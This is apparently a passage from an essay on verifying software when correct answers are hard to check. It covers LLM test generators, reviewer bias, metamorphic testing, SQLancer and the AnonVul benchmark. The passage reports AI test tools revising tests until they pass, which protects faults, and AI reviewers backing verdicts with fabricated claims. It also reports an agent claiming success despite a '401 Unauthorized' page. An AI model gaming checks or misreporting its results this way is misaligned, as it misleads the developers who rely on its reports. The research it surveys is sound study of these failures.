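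One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. It grades each patch with hidden tests and a maintainer-written rubric that covers behaviour, style and the project's conventions. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so a set of 100 tasks takes over 4,000 hours of skilled labour. Most of the verification work is therefore done before the first patch arrives, as with Wei's answer keys. A developer who trained a model on such a rubric would still face the problem seen in the medical experiments, where answers satisfied the rubric but got worse in other ways.

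### How a generated test can protect a fault

Developers also use AI tools to write the tests, and a tool that works from faulty code can write tests that require the fault. Suppose the tool proposes a test that expects the right price, $108, for the shop's $80 and $40 basket. The faulty discount function charges $116, so the test fails. A developer would ask whether the test or the code is wrong, but many tools treat the code as correct and either discard the test or have the model revise it until it passes. The revised test expects $116, so it fails when someone corrects the function, which makes the correction look like a mistake.

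Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured how often this happens. They ran three tools on 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory Python course and had a correct solution to each exercise for comparison. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent ran its tests, kept those that both passed and reached new lines of code, and told the model to avoid tests like those that failed. CoverUp tried to repair failing tests.

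| Result on the faulty and the correct program | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty, passes on correct (exposes the fault) | 194 | 470, all discarded | 400, all discarded |
| Fails on both (bad test) | 66 | 1,296, all discarded | 235, all discarded |
| Passes on both (misses the fault) | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on faulty, fails on correct (protects the fault) | 12 | 171 | 62 |

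A tool that keeps only passing tests cannot deliver one that exposes a fault in the current code, so the discards in the top row follow from the design. Surprisingly, about 60% of CoverAgent's surviving test suites and 68% of CoverUp's protected the fault, compared with 4% of Copilot's. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the programs.

CoverAgent discards failing tests because they take a lot of work to interpret. About a quarter of the 1,766 candidates it discarded would have exposed a fault, and the rest were bad tests, but someone would have had to read them all to tell the difference. Passing tests don't need that review, so the tool keeps them. The designers therefore built in a skew toward results that are easy to verify, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention lapsing.

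Mathews and Nagappan found the same behaviour in professional software. SymPy, a mathematics library, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. When they ran the two filtering tools on a version with this error, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary code, because every program in the main experiment was faulty. The same filter is useful on correct code, since any test that fails there is wrong. Student exercises are also short, and a tool may behave differently on a large project.

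The filter is only part of the problem, because a model may follow the code even without it. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, isolated this effect by asking four models whether the expected result in a test for a Java method was right. In the two relevant cases, the expected result was right, but the models saw either the correct method or a version with a planted fault. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted the right result 60% of the time with the correct method and 47% of the time with the faulty one. The other three models' acceptance rates fell by 7 to 16 percentage points.

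Accuracy also depended on names. When the researchers replaced descriptive names in developers' tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. A name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" shows what the programmer wanted, and without it the model must rely mostly on what the code does. All four models are old, and three of them rejected many right answers even when the code shown with them was correct, so the drop in accuracy is more informative than the accuracy itself.

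*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) followed such tests through the history of real projects. The researchers took 145 merged changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted small faults in them, such as an inverted condition. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests with access to the faulty code. The researchers also kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision, which an ordinary tool would discard, to see what that filter would have removed.

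Of the 16,416 tests, about 15% protected the planted fault (8.4% in Qiskit and 16.9% in each of the other two) and 4% exposed it. Most of the rest passed or failed regardless of the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling a function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred. A person would probably have found it odd that the default settings didn't work.

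Charoosaei and colleagues then carried each protective test forward through up to 49 later changes to the project. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still protected their fault at the end, and nearly all the others stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6 to 8% of the Qiskit and pandas cases. The simulation's design partly explains this persistence, since nobody in it reviews the generated tests or looks for the faults.

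When the researchers let faults from many changes accumulate in one codebase, protected faults accumulated too. They call this a deliberately adverse stress test. The result differs from drift because the number of protected faults grows with the project, while the chance that the next test protects a fault stays the same. It would become drift if old tests shaped new ones, for example if a model read the $116 test and took it as the shop's policy. The simulation can't show whether this happens, because the model wrote tests for each change without seeing the tests it wrote for earlier changes.

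Other results suggest that models don't always copy the code. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a study by Haroon and others of 22,374 program variants, in which many generated tests still matched the original program after the researchers had changed its behavior. Such tests would catch the change if it were a fault, but raise a false alarm if it were intended. They also cite a follow-up by Konstantinou's group, in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

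A description of the intended behaviour helps AI write tests that detect faults, but by very different amounts. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had a specification and inputs that triggered the fault. A tool described in *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (2025) did much better with bug reports. In 63% of cases, it wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed once a developer had fixed it. But a bug report already describes what is wrong, so the model only has to turn that description into a test. Martin-Lopez, Ernst and Pezzè (2025) warn that the few existing studies of AI-written oracles are less reliable because they use fairly small public benchmarks that models have probably seen in training.

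### Tests that ought to fail

According to Charoosaei and colleagues, Harman and others at Meta generate faulty versions of a program that reflect a specific concern, then have a model write tests that fail on those versions. The researchers judge the tests by how many planted faults they catch and whether engineers accept them. CoverAgent is based on Meta's research on TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to an existing suite.

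A test of this kind would stop someone from accidentally changing the shop's $100 threshold to $1,000. But because it has to pass on the current code, it could also preserve an existing fault. To catch a fault when it is introduced, a test has to fail on the new code, and someone then has to decide whether the failure reveals a fault or an intended change.

The previous version of the program can supply those failures with little effort. Charoosaei and colleagues report that in 99.8% of the comparable cases, the behaviour that a protective test required had not existed before the change. A tool that also ran each new test on the old version would have flagged nearly all of them. It would flag intended changes just as readily. If the shop raises its threshold to $120, a $110 basket gets a new price, and the comparison doesn't show whether that is a mistake. The old version makes it much easier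 to find a difference in behaviour, but judging whether the difference is a mistake takes as much work as before.

Studies disagree on whether models can write such tests. Charoosaei and colleagues cite Liu and others, who found that models can write tests that reproduce a fault introduced by a change. They also cite Haratian and others, who found that tests generated for a change rarely capture the change.

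### People who check and become more confident

Even when no filter has discarded the evidence of a fault, a person can look at that evidence and still be reassured. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from GPT-4. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered questions that were hard for non-specialists. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. Half of the participants discussed each question with the model. The other half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which ought to make a mistake easier to notice. Reading both sides improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Both results can hold because the model was usually right. For example, a 3-point loss on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point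 gain on the quarter it got wrong.

In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the answers. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

This is a problem for models that assume more checking effort always catches more errors, such as Huang and colleagues' delegation model. If people look for evidence that supports an answer and find it, an hour of checking may make a wrong answer look safer. An overseer who records only that somebody checked would still count that hour as oversight.

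Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, possibly because they talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues think part of the original success came from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

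Neither study compared answers that were easy to check with answers that were hard to check. The results therefore show how well people check, but provide little evidence about what they choose to check.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

AI reviewers' explanations can also be harder to score than their verdicts. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 64 pairs of functions. Each pair contained a function with a use-after-free fault (the program uses memory it has already released) and the repaired version. Two security experts then read the models' explanations.

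The models' verdicts were correct 46 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models named the right type of fault in only 3 to 16% of cases and called both versions vulnerable in 33 to 58% of pairs. With accuracy this close to guessing, many correct verdicts will be right by luck, which makes it less surprising that Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

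They estimate that about 60% of correct verdicts included fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed figures are more mixed. Sonnet 5 supported 44% of its answers with claims about outside facts, such as a known vulnerability, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited outside facts. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers relied on assumptions about code the model couldn't see.

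In one example, a program releases an entry in memory and then uses the entry's name. The model correctly reports a use-after-free, but attributes it to an earlier function because an outdated comment describes that function as releasing the entry. A second model that judges the explanation relies on the same comment. An engineer who trusted the explanation would fix the wrong line.

Hu and colleagues make the explanation easier to check with a system called VERA, which has the model fill in a record of where the program allocates, releases and uses each piece of memory. Software can then compare most entries with the code. VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model reading ordinary prose had missed. It checks whether an explanation is consistent with the code and with itself, but this doesn't establish that the verdict is right.

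The method suits memory faults because a piece of memory has only a few possible states and the rules for using it are the same in every program. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to things like login sessions, but each new kind of flaw needs its own states and rules. Nobody has written these for a shop's discount policy, so a team that adopted the method today would get better explanations of memory faults but no help with prices.

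### What reviewers ask for

A researcher could measure a shift of attention directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same code, running the automatic checks for only one group, and comparing what each group examines. None of the studies above does this, but some records of real reviews give more direct evidence of such a shift than a comparison of pass rates does.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches meant to make programs faster. Reading the code rarely shows whether they do, so someone has to run it and measure. In the paper's data, 61% of rejections gave no reason, and reviewers asked for a measurement in 3%. The researchers measured 30 merged fixes written by coding agents. On the main workload, 18 met the study's standard for an improvement, while 9 had no significant benefit or made performance worse. The tests submitted with the fixes were little help, because in 17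 of 28 cases they also passed on the unfixed code.

So reviewers rarely requested the one check that would have settled the question, which would have taken more effort than reading. The study gives no figures for how often the same reviewers asked about things that are easy to check, such as formatting, and some may have run their own measurements without mentioning it. The result fits a skew toward what is easy to check better than METR's comparisons do, but it doesn't show that ease of checking caused the skew.

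Reviewers don't seem to prefer weak tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that coding agents had made to test files, and found that 80.2% had weak checks on the result or no explicit ones. That figure overstates the problem, because a change to an existing file may rely on checks already there. In new files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent. Projects merged 59.7% of contributions with strong checks and 72.6% of those with weak ones, but the strong ones added about four times as much code and went to more popular projects. After the researchers adjusted for size, popularity and other differences, strong checks made a merge more likely.

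*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) provides rare evidence of how a reviewer's criteria change over time. It describes a system in which AI coding agents evolve together with the AI reviewers that judge them. One reviewer began by passing or failing code on its general quality, and the system replaced it three times. Each replacement narrowed the definition of failure to defects visible in the diff, the list of lines that a patch adds or removes. The third replacement descended from an earlier reviewer, not from the second, so it didn't inherit the second's rules. This makes it less likely that the narrowing was a single accident.

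This resembles drift more than any result in the other studies does. A reviewer may be unable to spot a wrong price in the diff if the shop's policy is in another document. However, the evolved rules still cover obviously wrong behaviour and missing essential cases, so the reviewer wasn't looking only for crashes. The system also scored its reviewers against known answers, and a narrower definition may just have been more accurate. Three replacements in one system are too few to show which explanation is right.

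### How sure a reviewer should be before reporting

One of the evolved reviewers had the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass." This rule favours precision over recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports). Developers have good reason to want this, because every false alarm takes time to dismiss and people stop reading reports from a reviewer that is usually wrong.

Whether the rule is sensible depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected fault is real, *F* the cost of dismissing a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Reporting is worthwhile when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

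*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A reviewer who passes a patch when the evidence is evenly balanced has set the threshold for rejection at a 50% or higher chance of a fault. That is right only if rejecting a correct patch is at least as bad as passing a faulty one. This may well be true when the fault is a spelling mistake in a comment, but it almost certainly isn't when the fault puts a wrong price on every order.

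The formula also shows how a preference for precision can unintentionally favour reports of crashes. Suppose that missing either a crash or a pricing fault costs $500. A developer can dismiss a false crash report for $5 by running the attached input, so the reviewer should report a suspected crash when it is more than 1% likely to be real. Checking a suspected pricing fault means reading the discount policy and perhaps asking the shop's owner. If that costs $200, the threshold is 29%. A reviewer who is 20% sure of each fault should therefore report the crash but not the pricing fault, even though both do equal harm.

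A single threshold for all faults avoids this difference but wastes money in another way. A 29% threshold would make the reviewer hold back crash reports that a developer could have settled in a minute, while a 1% threshold would make it send the developer too many doubtful reports about prices.

A better approach is to lower the cost of dismissing a report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) has a section on this called "Make correctness cheap to challenge". If the reviewer attached the $80 and $40 basket, the $116 charge and the relevant line of the discount policy, a developer might be able to check the report for $20. The threshold for reporting would fall to about 4%, so the reviewer who is 20% sure should also report the price.

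## Metamorphic testing and other partial checks for logic failures

A tester can sometimes show that an output is wrong without knowing the right answer, by running the program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent with each other. Researchers introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. In the online shop, for example, the order in which a customer adds items to the basket shouldn't affect the price. But the faulty discount function charges $116 for an $80 item followed by a $40 item, and $112 for the same items in reverse order. The tester can tell that at least one of those prices is wrong without knowing that the right one is $108.

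### How metamorphic testing works

The first basket is the source input, and the reversed basket is the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation has two parts: an input relation, which describes how the inputs differ, and an output relation, which describes how the outputs must then compare. Just and Schweiggert, in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, define this as an implication. For two inputs and the intended function *f*, it is

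(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∈ *R*ᵢₙ ⇒ (*x*₁, *x*₂, *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) ∈ *R*ₒᵤₜ.

For the shop, *R*ᵢₙ contains every pair of baskets in which the second lists the first's items in reverse order, and *R*ₒᵤₜ requires *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). The tester runs the program on two inputs that satisfy *R*ᵢₙ. If the outputs violate *R*ₒᵤₜ, the program doesn't compute *f*.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, give the procedure in five steps:

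1. Find a property that the program must have, usually from its specification, and write it as a relation.
2. Choose source inputs by any ordinary method, such as picking them at random.
3. Build the follow-up inputs from the source inputs.
4. Run the program on all of them.
5. Check the outputs against the relation.

Only the first step needs someone who understands what the program is for. A computer can do the rest unattended, as with a crash oracle. The renaming check in the train puzzles used a metamorphic relation.

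A relation can also involve more than two runs, and a follow-up input can depend on an earlier output. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns. A tester can pick a town along the route it returns, then ask for the shortest route from the start to that town and from that town to the destination. The lengths of these two routes must add up to the length of the original route.

Metamorphic relations are most useful when nobody knows the right answer. In *Oracles are Hardly Attain'd, And Hardly Understood*, Chan and Tse (2013) tested a program that calculates temperatures across a heated plate from the temperatures along its edges. They introduced a fault by changing one variable name, and the program still passed the usual special cases, such as a plate with the same temperature on every edge.

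The program divides the plate into a grid, and a chemical engineer would expect a finer grid to give an answer at least as close to the truth. If a coarse, a medium and a fine grid give the temperatures *a*, *b* and *c* at the same point, *a* can't lie strictly between *b* and *c*, because both should be at least as close to the true temperature as *a* is. At one point, the faulty program gave 189.925, 189.953 and 188.657. The first number lies between the other two, so the program is wrong, although the relation doesn't give the true temperature.

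### Faults that satisfy the relation

Like any partial oracle, a valid relation can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Whether the shop's tester catches the fault depends partly on the basket. With two $60 items, the faulty function charges $114 instead of $108, but the tester misses the error because reversing the order of two equal items doesn't change the total.

A more effective relation is that replacing all the items with a single item of the same total value shouldn't change the price either. The faulty function charges $108 for one $120 item, which doesn't match $114. This relation exposes every wrong price the fault produces, because the function always prices single items correctly.

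Neither relation reveals the error if the function takes 15% off the whole order instead of 10%. It then charges $102 for the $80 and $40 items, whichever is listed first, and the same for a single $120 item. More relations of the same kind wouldn't help, because they hold for any discount rate. To tell 10% from 15%, a relation has to include some information about the rate.

The range check from earlier requires a charge between 90% and 100% of the listed total, so it rejects $102 but accepts the $116 that the reversal exposed. The two partial oracles therefore catch different faults. But a version that discounts by only 5% charges $114 and passes the range check and both relations.

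A relation can also be wrong. Suppose the shop rounds the price of each discounted item to the nearest cent. Three items at $33.35 then cost $30.02 each, or $90.06 in total, while a single item at $100.05 costs $90.05. A test based on the single-item relation would report a fault in a correct program unless the tester allowed a difference of a few cents.

### How much of an exact oracle's power a few relations recover

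Liu and colleagues measured how close metamorphic testing comes to an exact oracle. They took five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, including one that packs items into several knapsacks and one that multiplies matrices, and made thousands of faulty versions with one small change in each. The original program served as the exact oracle. If crashes alone reveal *n*ᶜ faults, the exact oracle reveals *n*ᵒ and the relations reveal *n*ᵐ, the share of the gap that the relations recover is

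(*n*ᵐ − *n*ᶜ) / (*n*ᵒ − *n*ᶜ).

For example, if crashes reveal 40 faults, the relations reveal 80 and the exact oracle reveals 90, the relations recover 80% of the gap between crashes and the oracle. Each method ran about 1,000 inputs on each program.

Computing students with no practical experience of testing wrote the relations. They had three hours of training and then 90 minutes to work alone on each program. Each student found about two to six valid relations per program, which gave 99 different relations in total.

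Of these 99 relations, 97 caught faults that never caused a crash. Used alone, 55 relations recovered at least half of the gap, and 19 recovered at least 90%. Randomly chosen sets of three to six relations, depending on the program, were enough to recover 90% of the gap on average. All the relations for a program together recovered between 96% and 118%. The figure can exceed 100% because the follow-up inputs triggered some faults that the exact oracle's random inputs did not.

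The relations also revealed three real faults in two of the original programs, which Liu and colleagues had to fix before using those programs as oracles.

The variety of metamorphic relations mattered as well as their number. Four people with experience of metamorphic testing grouped the relations by similarity. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, picking relations from different groups revealed significantly more faults than picking them at random, and gave steadier results.

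Liu and colleagues use polynomials to explain why a few relations can succeed. Two different polynomials of degree *n* can agree at no more than *n* points, so a few random points will almost certainly tell them apart. By analogy, a faulty program usually gives wrong answers on most inputs, so a few varied conditions should expose it. The analogy works less well for the 15% discount function, which is wrong for every order over $100 but still satisfies the relations a tester is likely to think of first.

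Most of the faults in the experiment were of an easier kind, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The programs also had clear specifications and implemented textbook algorithms that the students understood. By contrast, the programmer and the tester may both misunderstand the shop's policy.

Just and Schweiggert tested a larger program, about 4,400 lines of an encoder for JPEG 2000 images. They planted 1,977 faults in its calculations and 206 in the way its parts fit together, such as setting an image's height where the code should set its width. They then tried five relations. For example, brightening every pixel by the same amount should change only the average brightness in the output, and flipping the image across its diagonal should flip the output.

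| Change to the input image | Calculation faults caught | Integration faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every color value | 89% | 73% |
| Multiply every color value | 87% | 71% |
| Flip across the diagonal | 91% | 58% |
| Add empty columns on one side | 84% | 41% |
| Invert the colors | 81% | 42% |
| All five relations | 96% | 97% |

These percentages overstate the relations' effectiveness, because roughly 40% of the calculation faults and 20% of the integration faults caused a runtime error that was detectable without any relation. With those faults excluded, as in Liu and colleagues' measure, the five relations together caught about 94% of the remaining calculation faults and 96% of the remaining integration faults. The diagonal flip alone caught about 85% and 47%, respectively. It was the best relation for calculation faults but a mediocre one for integration faults, so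 a tester who chose relations by their record on calculations would have missed many integration faults.

### Wrong answers from databases

This approach has had its largest successes in database software. The shop might ask its database for every order over $100. If the database crashes, someone will notice, but if it leaves out one order, the shop may never find out. Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich call this kind of incorrect result a logic bug.

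Developers had already tested the major databases heavily. SQLite, which runs in most phones and browsers, had been fuzzed, and its tests took every branch of its code in both directions. CockroachDB's developers had run a fuzzer that found 70 bugs, such as crashes and hangs, in three years. Fuzzers like this one don't detect a missing row because it doesn't cause a crash. CockroachDB's developers wrote that such testing is "not able to deduce correctness".

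Rigger and Su built a tool called SQLancer, which generates random databases and queries and checks the results in three ways.

*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes the first method, which is an exact check on a single row rather than a metamorphic relation. SQLancer picks a row, generates a random condition and uses its own code to check whether the condition is true of that row. If it isn't, SQLancer adjusts the condition until it is. It then queries the database for every row that meets the condition, and the result must include the chosen row. In one test, a column held 0, 1, 2 and NULL, which marks a missing value, and the query was for every value that is not 1. SQLite wrongly left out the NULL because of a bug dating from 2013.

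The other two methods compare the database's answers with each other. *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes a way to find mistakes in the shortcuts that databases take to avoid reading every row. The source query selects all rows that meet a condition, which lets the database use its shortcuts. The follow-up query makes the database evaluate the condition on every row and return true or false. The number of rows from the first query must equal the number of "true" results from the second. In one test, the table contained only −1, and the condition was that the value starts with a minus sign. SQLite returned no rows for the first query but one "true" for the second.

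The third method comes from *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020). A condition in SQL, the language of database queries, can be true, false or unknown, so SQLancer splits a query into three, one for each outcome. For example, orders over $100, orders not over $100 and orders with an unknown total must together make up the full list of orders.

| Method | Logic bugs | All bugs |
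|---|---|---|
| Check one chosen row | 61 | 96 |
| Compare optimized and unoptimized queries | 51 | 159 |
| Split the query into three | 77 | 175 |

The 189 logic bugs are strong evidence that crash-seeking tests had missed many wrong results. But SQLancer also found many bugs without the metamorphic checks. In the campaign with unoptimized queries, 50 of the 159 bugs were crashes, hangs or failed internal checks, and 58 were unexpected error messages. So earlier fuzzing had missed crashes too, and part of SQLancer's success comes from better random queries. The metamorphic relation accounts for the other 51 bugs, which were wrong results that a crash oracle would have missed on the same queries.

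False alarms were rare. Of the 168 reports in that campaign, developers closed 7 because the behavior was intended or the relation didn't apply.

Other researchers have since added relations. *Pinolo* (2023) changes a query so that the new answer must contain the old one or be contained in it. For example, orders over $100 must all be among the orders over $50. *Pinolo* found 41 logic bugs. Jiang and Su (2024), in *Detecting Logic Bugs in Database Engines via Equivalent Expression Transformation*, found another 35 in five databases that people had already tested extensively.

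The same approach works for compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. A tester can compile one program with and without optimization, or add code that never runs, and check that both versions print the same output. Liu and colleagues cite work in which metamorphic testing found real faults in two C compilers. Most databases offer no way to switch optimization off, so Rigger and Su rewrite the query instead.

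### Checking who may do what

Databases suit metamorphic testing because the rules of SQL apply to every table, whereas the rules about who may see a customer's account differ between applications. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find violations of such application-specific rules. It contains 132 business-logic vulnerabilities disclosed in open-source software between January 2025 and March 2026.

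One of them comes from Graylog, a shared application for managing system logs. A user with the Reader role may create access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, but only for their own account. The request to create a token includes the ID of the user who will own it. Graylog's code checked whether the requester could create tokens, but not whether they could create one for that user. A Reader could therefore look up an administrator's public ID, put it in an ordinary request and receive a token with the administrator's powers.

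Graylog reports success just as it does for a legitimate request, so nothing in the response reveals the problem. AnonVul's oracle instead records who made the request and who owns the new token.

| Request | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reader creates a token for themselves | Success | No violation |
| Reader creates a token for the administrator, vulnerable version | Success | Violation |
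| Reader creates a token for the administrator, patched version | No token | No violation |

A tester could write the same rule as a metamorphic relation. The source input is a Reader's request for their own token, the follow-up input changes only the token's owner, and the output relation requires the first request to succeed and the second to be refused. As with the discount rate, the relation works only because someone has written the application's policy into it.

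Each of the 132 tasks has an oracle that checks mainly for one kind of evidence. For 59 tasks, it compares the application's stored data with a snapshot from before the attempt. For another 59, it checks whether protected content reached someone who shouldn't have it. For the remaining 14, it checks for a side effect, such as a message to another system. Yang and colleagues tested each task by running a known attack on the vulnerable version and on a patched one. They accepted the task only if the oracle reported a violation on the vulnerable version and none on the patched one. They later reviewed every agent's run and found no wrong verdicts.

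The best of the six agents, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in only 23.11% of its attempts, and all six together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Each agent tried each task twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt.

More time and money helped little. Yang and colleagues picked ten flaws that no agent had found, added two newer models and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. Only 8 of 160 scheduled attempts succeeded, and 5 of those finished within the original limits. The companies' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, so the test didn't measure how well that model could do.

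AnonVul has no matched group of memory errors, so the 23% doesn't show how much harder logic flaws are than memory errors. That comparison would require running the same agents under the same limits on the same kinds of application, with memory errors of similar age and complexity. The score also depends on how Yang and colleagues set up the test. They disguised each application so that agents couldn't recall published vulnerabilities. On 20 of the tasks, restoring the names raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. Agents also get no credit for finding a genuine flaw other than the target, so GPT-5.4 failed one task despite reporting four real defects.

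The most common reason for failure, in 35% of the failed attempts, was that the agent never worked out who should be barred from doing what. In another 14%, the agent misjudged its own results. One agent claimed success because the server had returned the standard code for a successful request, although the page read "401 Unauthorized". So a large part of the difficulty was knowing what would count as a violation, which the oracle's author already knew.

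### Who writes the relations and what they cost

The students' results suggest that writing metamorphic relations can take little time. On average, relations from three students were enough to recover 90% of the gap on any of the five programs. At 90 minutes each, three students would spend four and a half hours on a program. Relying on one student was less reliable. Of the 51 sets of relations, each written by one student for one program, 30 recovered at least 90% of the gap and three recovered less than half.

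Someone also has to check that the relations are valid. The students proposed 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones. Their trainer could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute, but knew the specifications very well. In a company, the person who knows the discount policy that well may not be a tester.

Other work needs rarer knowledge, as with the heated plate, which needed someone who understood when numerical solutions converge. For databases, *DIRT* (2026) notes that each new oracle in SQLancer amounts to a research paper, and that connecting SQLancer to another database is time-consuming. Some relations also need more code than others. To check a single row, Rigger and Su had to reimplement the database's own operators, and one text-matching operator took more than 50 lines. Comparing optimized and unoptimized queries avoids this reimplementation. Each image relation took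 Just and Schweiggert 327 to 398 lines, or 7 to 9% of the size of the code under test.

A metamorphic relation costs the same to write however many faults it reveals, so its value depends on how widely it applies. Suppose a relation costs $2,000 to write and each fault it reveals costs $100 to confirm. If it reveals *n* faults, the total cost per fault is $100 + $2,000/*n*. With five faults, that is $500, the same as the cost of a logic fault in the earlier budget example. In that example, logic faults deserved priority over crashes only if they cost less than $150 each. The relation would have to reveal more than 40 faults to bring the cost below that threshold.

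A rule about the order of items might reach that number if it applies to every function that totals a basket, across many shops. A rule about who may create tokens in Graylog covers one feature of one application and might never find more than one fault. The Graylog rule could still be worth writing, because a Reader with an administrator's token can do far more than three times as much harm as a crash.

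AI models could reduce this work. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyze the vulnerabilities and set up the applications, and people checked the description of each flaw against the public advisory, the patch and the code. This shows that a model can help write an oracle for a known flaw, but it's weaker evidence about unknown flaws, because a patch shows which rule the old code broke. A model given only the faulty discount function might conclude that the order of items is supposed to matter, and never propose a test that reverses it. Its tests would then treat the faulty behavior as correct, much like the generated test that expected $116.

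### Whether relations create a new skew

Metamorphic relations narrow the gap between how easily crashes and logic faults can be verified, but they help with some logic faults much more than others. A fault that breaks a general rule, such as the one about item order, becomes almost as easy to confirm as a crash, while a wrong discount rate remains hard to confirm. An overseer who relied on general relations would therefore find many violations of general rules and few misread policies, and could mistake these for a representative sample of logic faults.

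SQLancer is an example of this. *Parser Knows Best* (2025) argues that SQLancer generates only queries that fit its relations, so it rarely exercises unusual features and isn't suited to finding memory corruption. In this case, the bias is away from memory errors. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) reports that SQLancer's design suits single-table queries and that it overlooks many bugs when extended to multi-table joins. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) goes further, saying that none of SQLancer's techniques was designed to explore join optimizations. That seems too strong, since *DIRT* lists one for that purpose. All three papers present rival tools, which is an incentive to stress SQLancer's gaps.

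Rigger and Su acknowledge that their comparison of optimized and unoptimized queries doesn't directly cover totals and averages over many rows. They also stopped SQLancer from generating nested queries and functions that involve random numbers or the current time, because these can give different results even in a correct database. This kept false alarms low, but SQLancer couldn't find faults in those features.

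Rigger and Su also favored databases whose developers responded quickly. SQLite's developers often fixed a bug within hours, so the pair spent far more time on SQLite, where they found 110 of the 159 bugs. They stopped testing MariaDB after their first reports because they found it hard to filter out duplicates. SQLancer also avoided patterns that triggered a known bug until someone fixed it, so slow repairs could hide related faults. These choices make sense for a small team, but because of them the bug counts don't show that SQLite has more faults than MariaDB.

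This comes close to drift, because the response to earlier reports influenced where the team looked next. But the choice of relations went against drift, because the method that splits a query into three covers totals, averages and other features that the previous method left out, and later researchers looked for further gaps. Researchers have good reason to look for gaps, since a new kind of bug makes a better paper than more of the old kind. A company that chose its relations by how many bugs each had found last year would tend to keep the ones it already had. No study here measured whether companies choose relations this way.

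Testers can limit the skew by choosing relations that differ from each other and by writing at least some from the policy itself. For the shop, they could add the relation that an order over $100 costs exactly 10% less than it would without the discount. This is almost the exact oracle that the shop lacked at the start. Someone who knows the policy can write it in a minute, and it catches the 5% and 15% versions as well as the original fault.

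## Consistency checks and second opinions from other models

Suppose the online shop asks an AI model how likely its orders are to rise next year, and the model answers 60%. Nobody can grade that answer for a year. But if the shop asks in a separate conversation how likely orders are not to rise, and the model answers 55%, the two probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. This is a consistency check, which applies the idea of a metamorphic relation to judgments, forecasts and arguments. It requires one extra question. The shop could also ask a second model the original question and compare the two models' answers.

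### Judgments that people can't grade

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers people can't grade, including models better than any person at the task. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no person can tell whether a rating is right. But rotating a board with no pawns and no castling changes nothing about the game, so the rating shouldn't change either.

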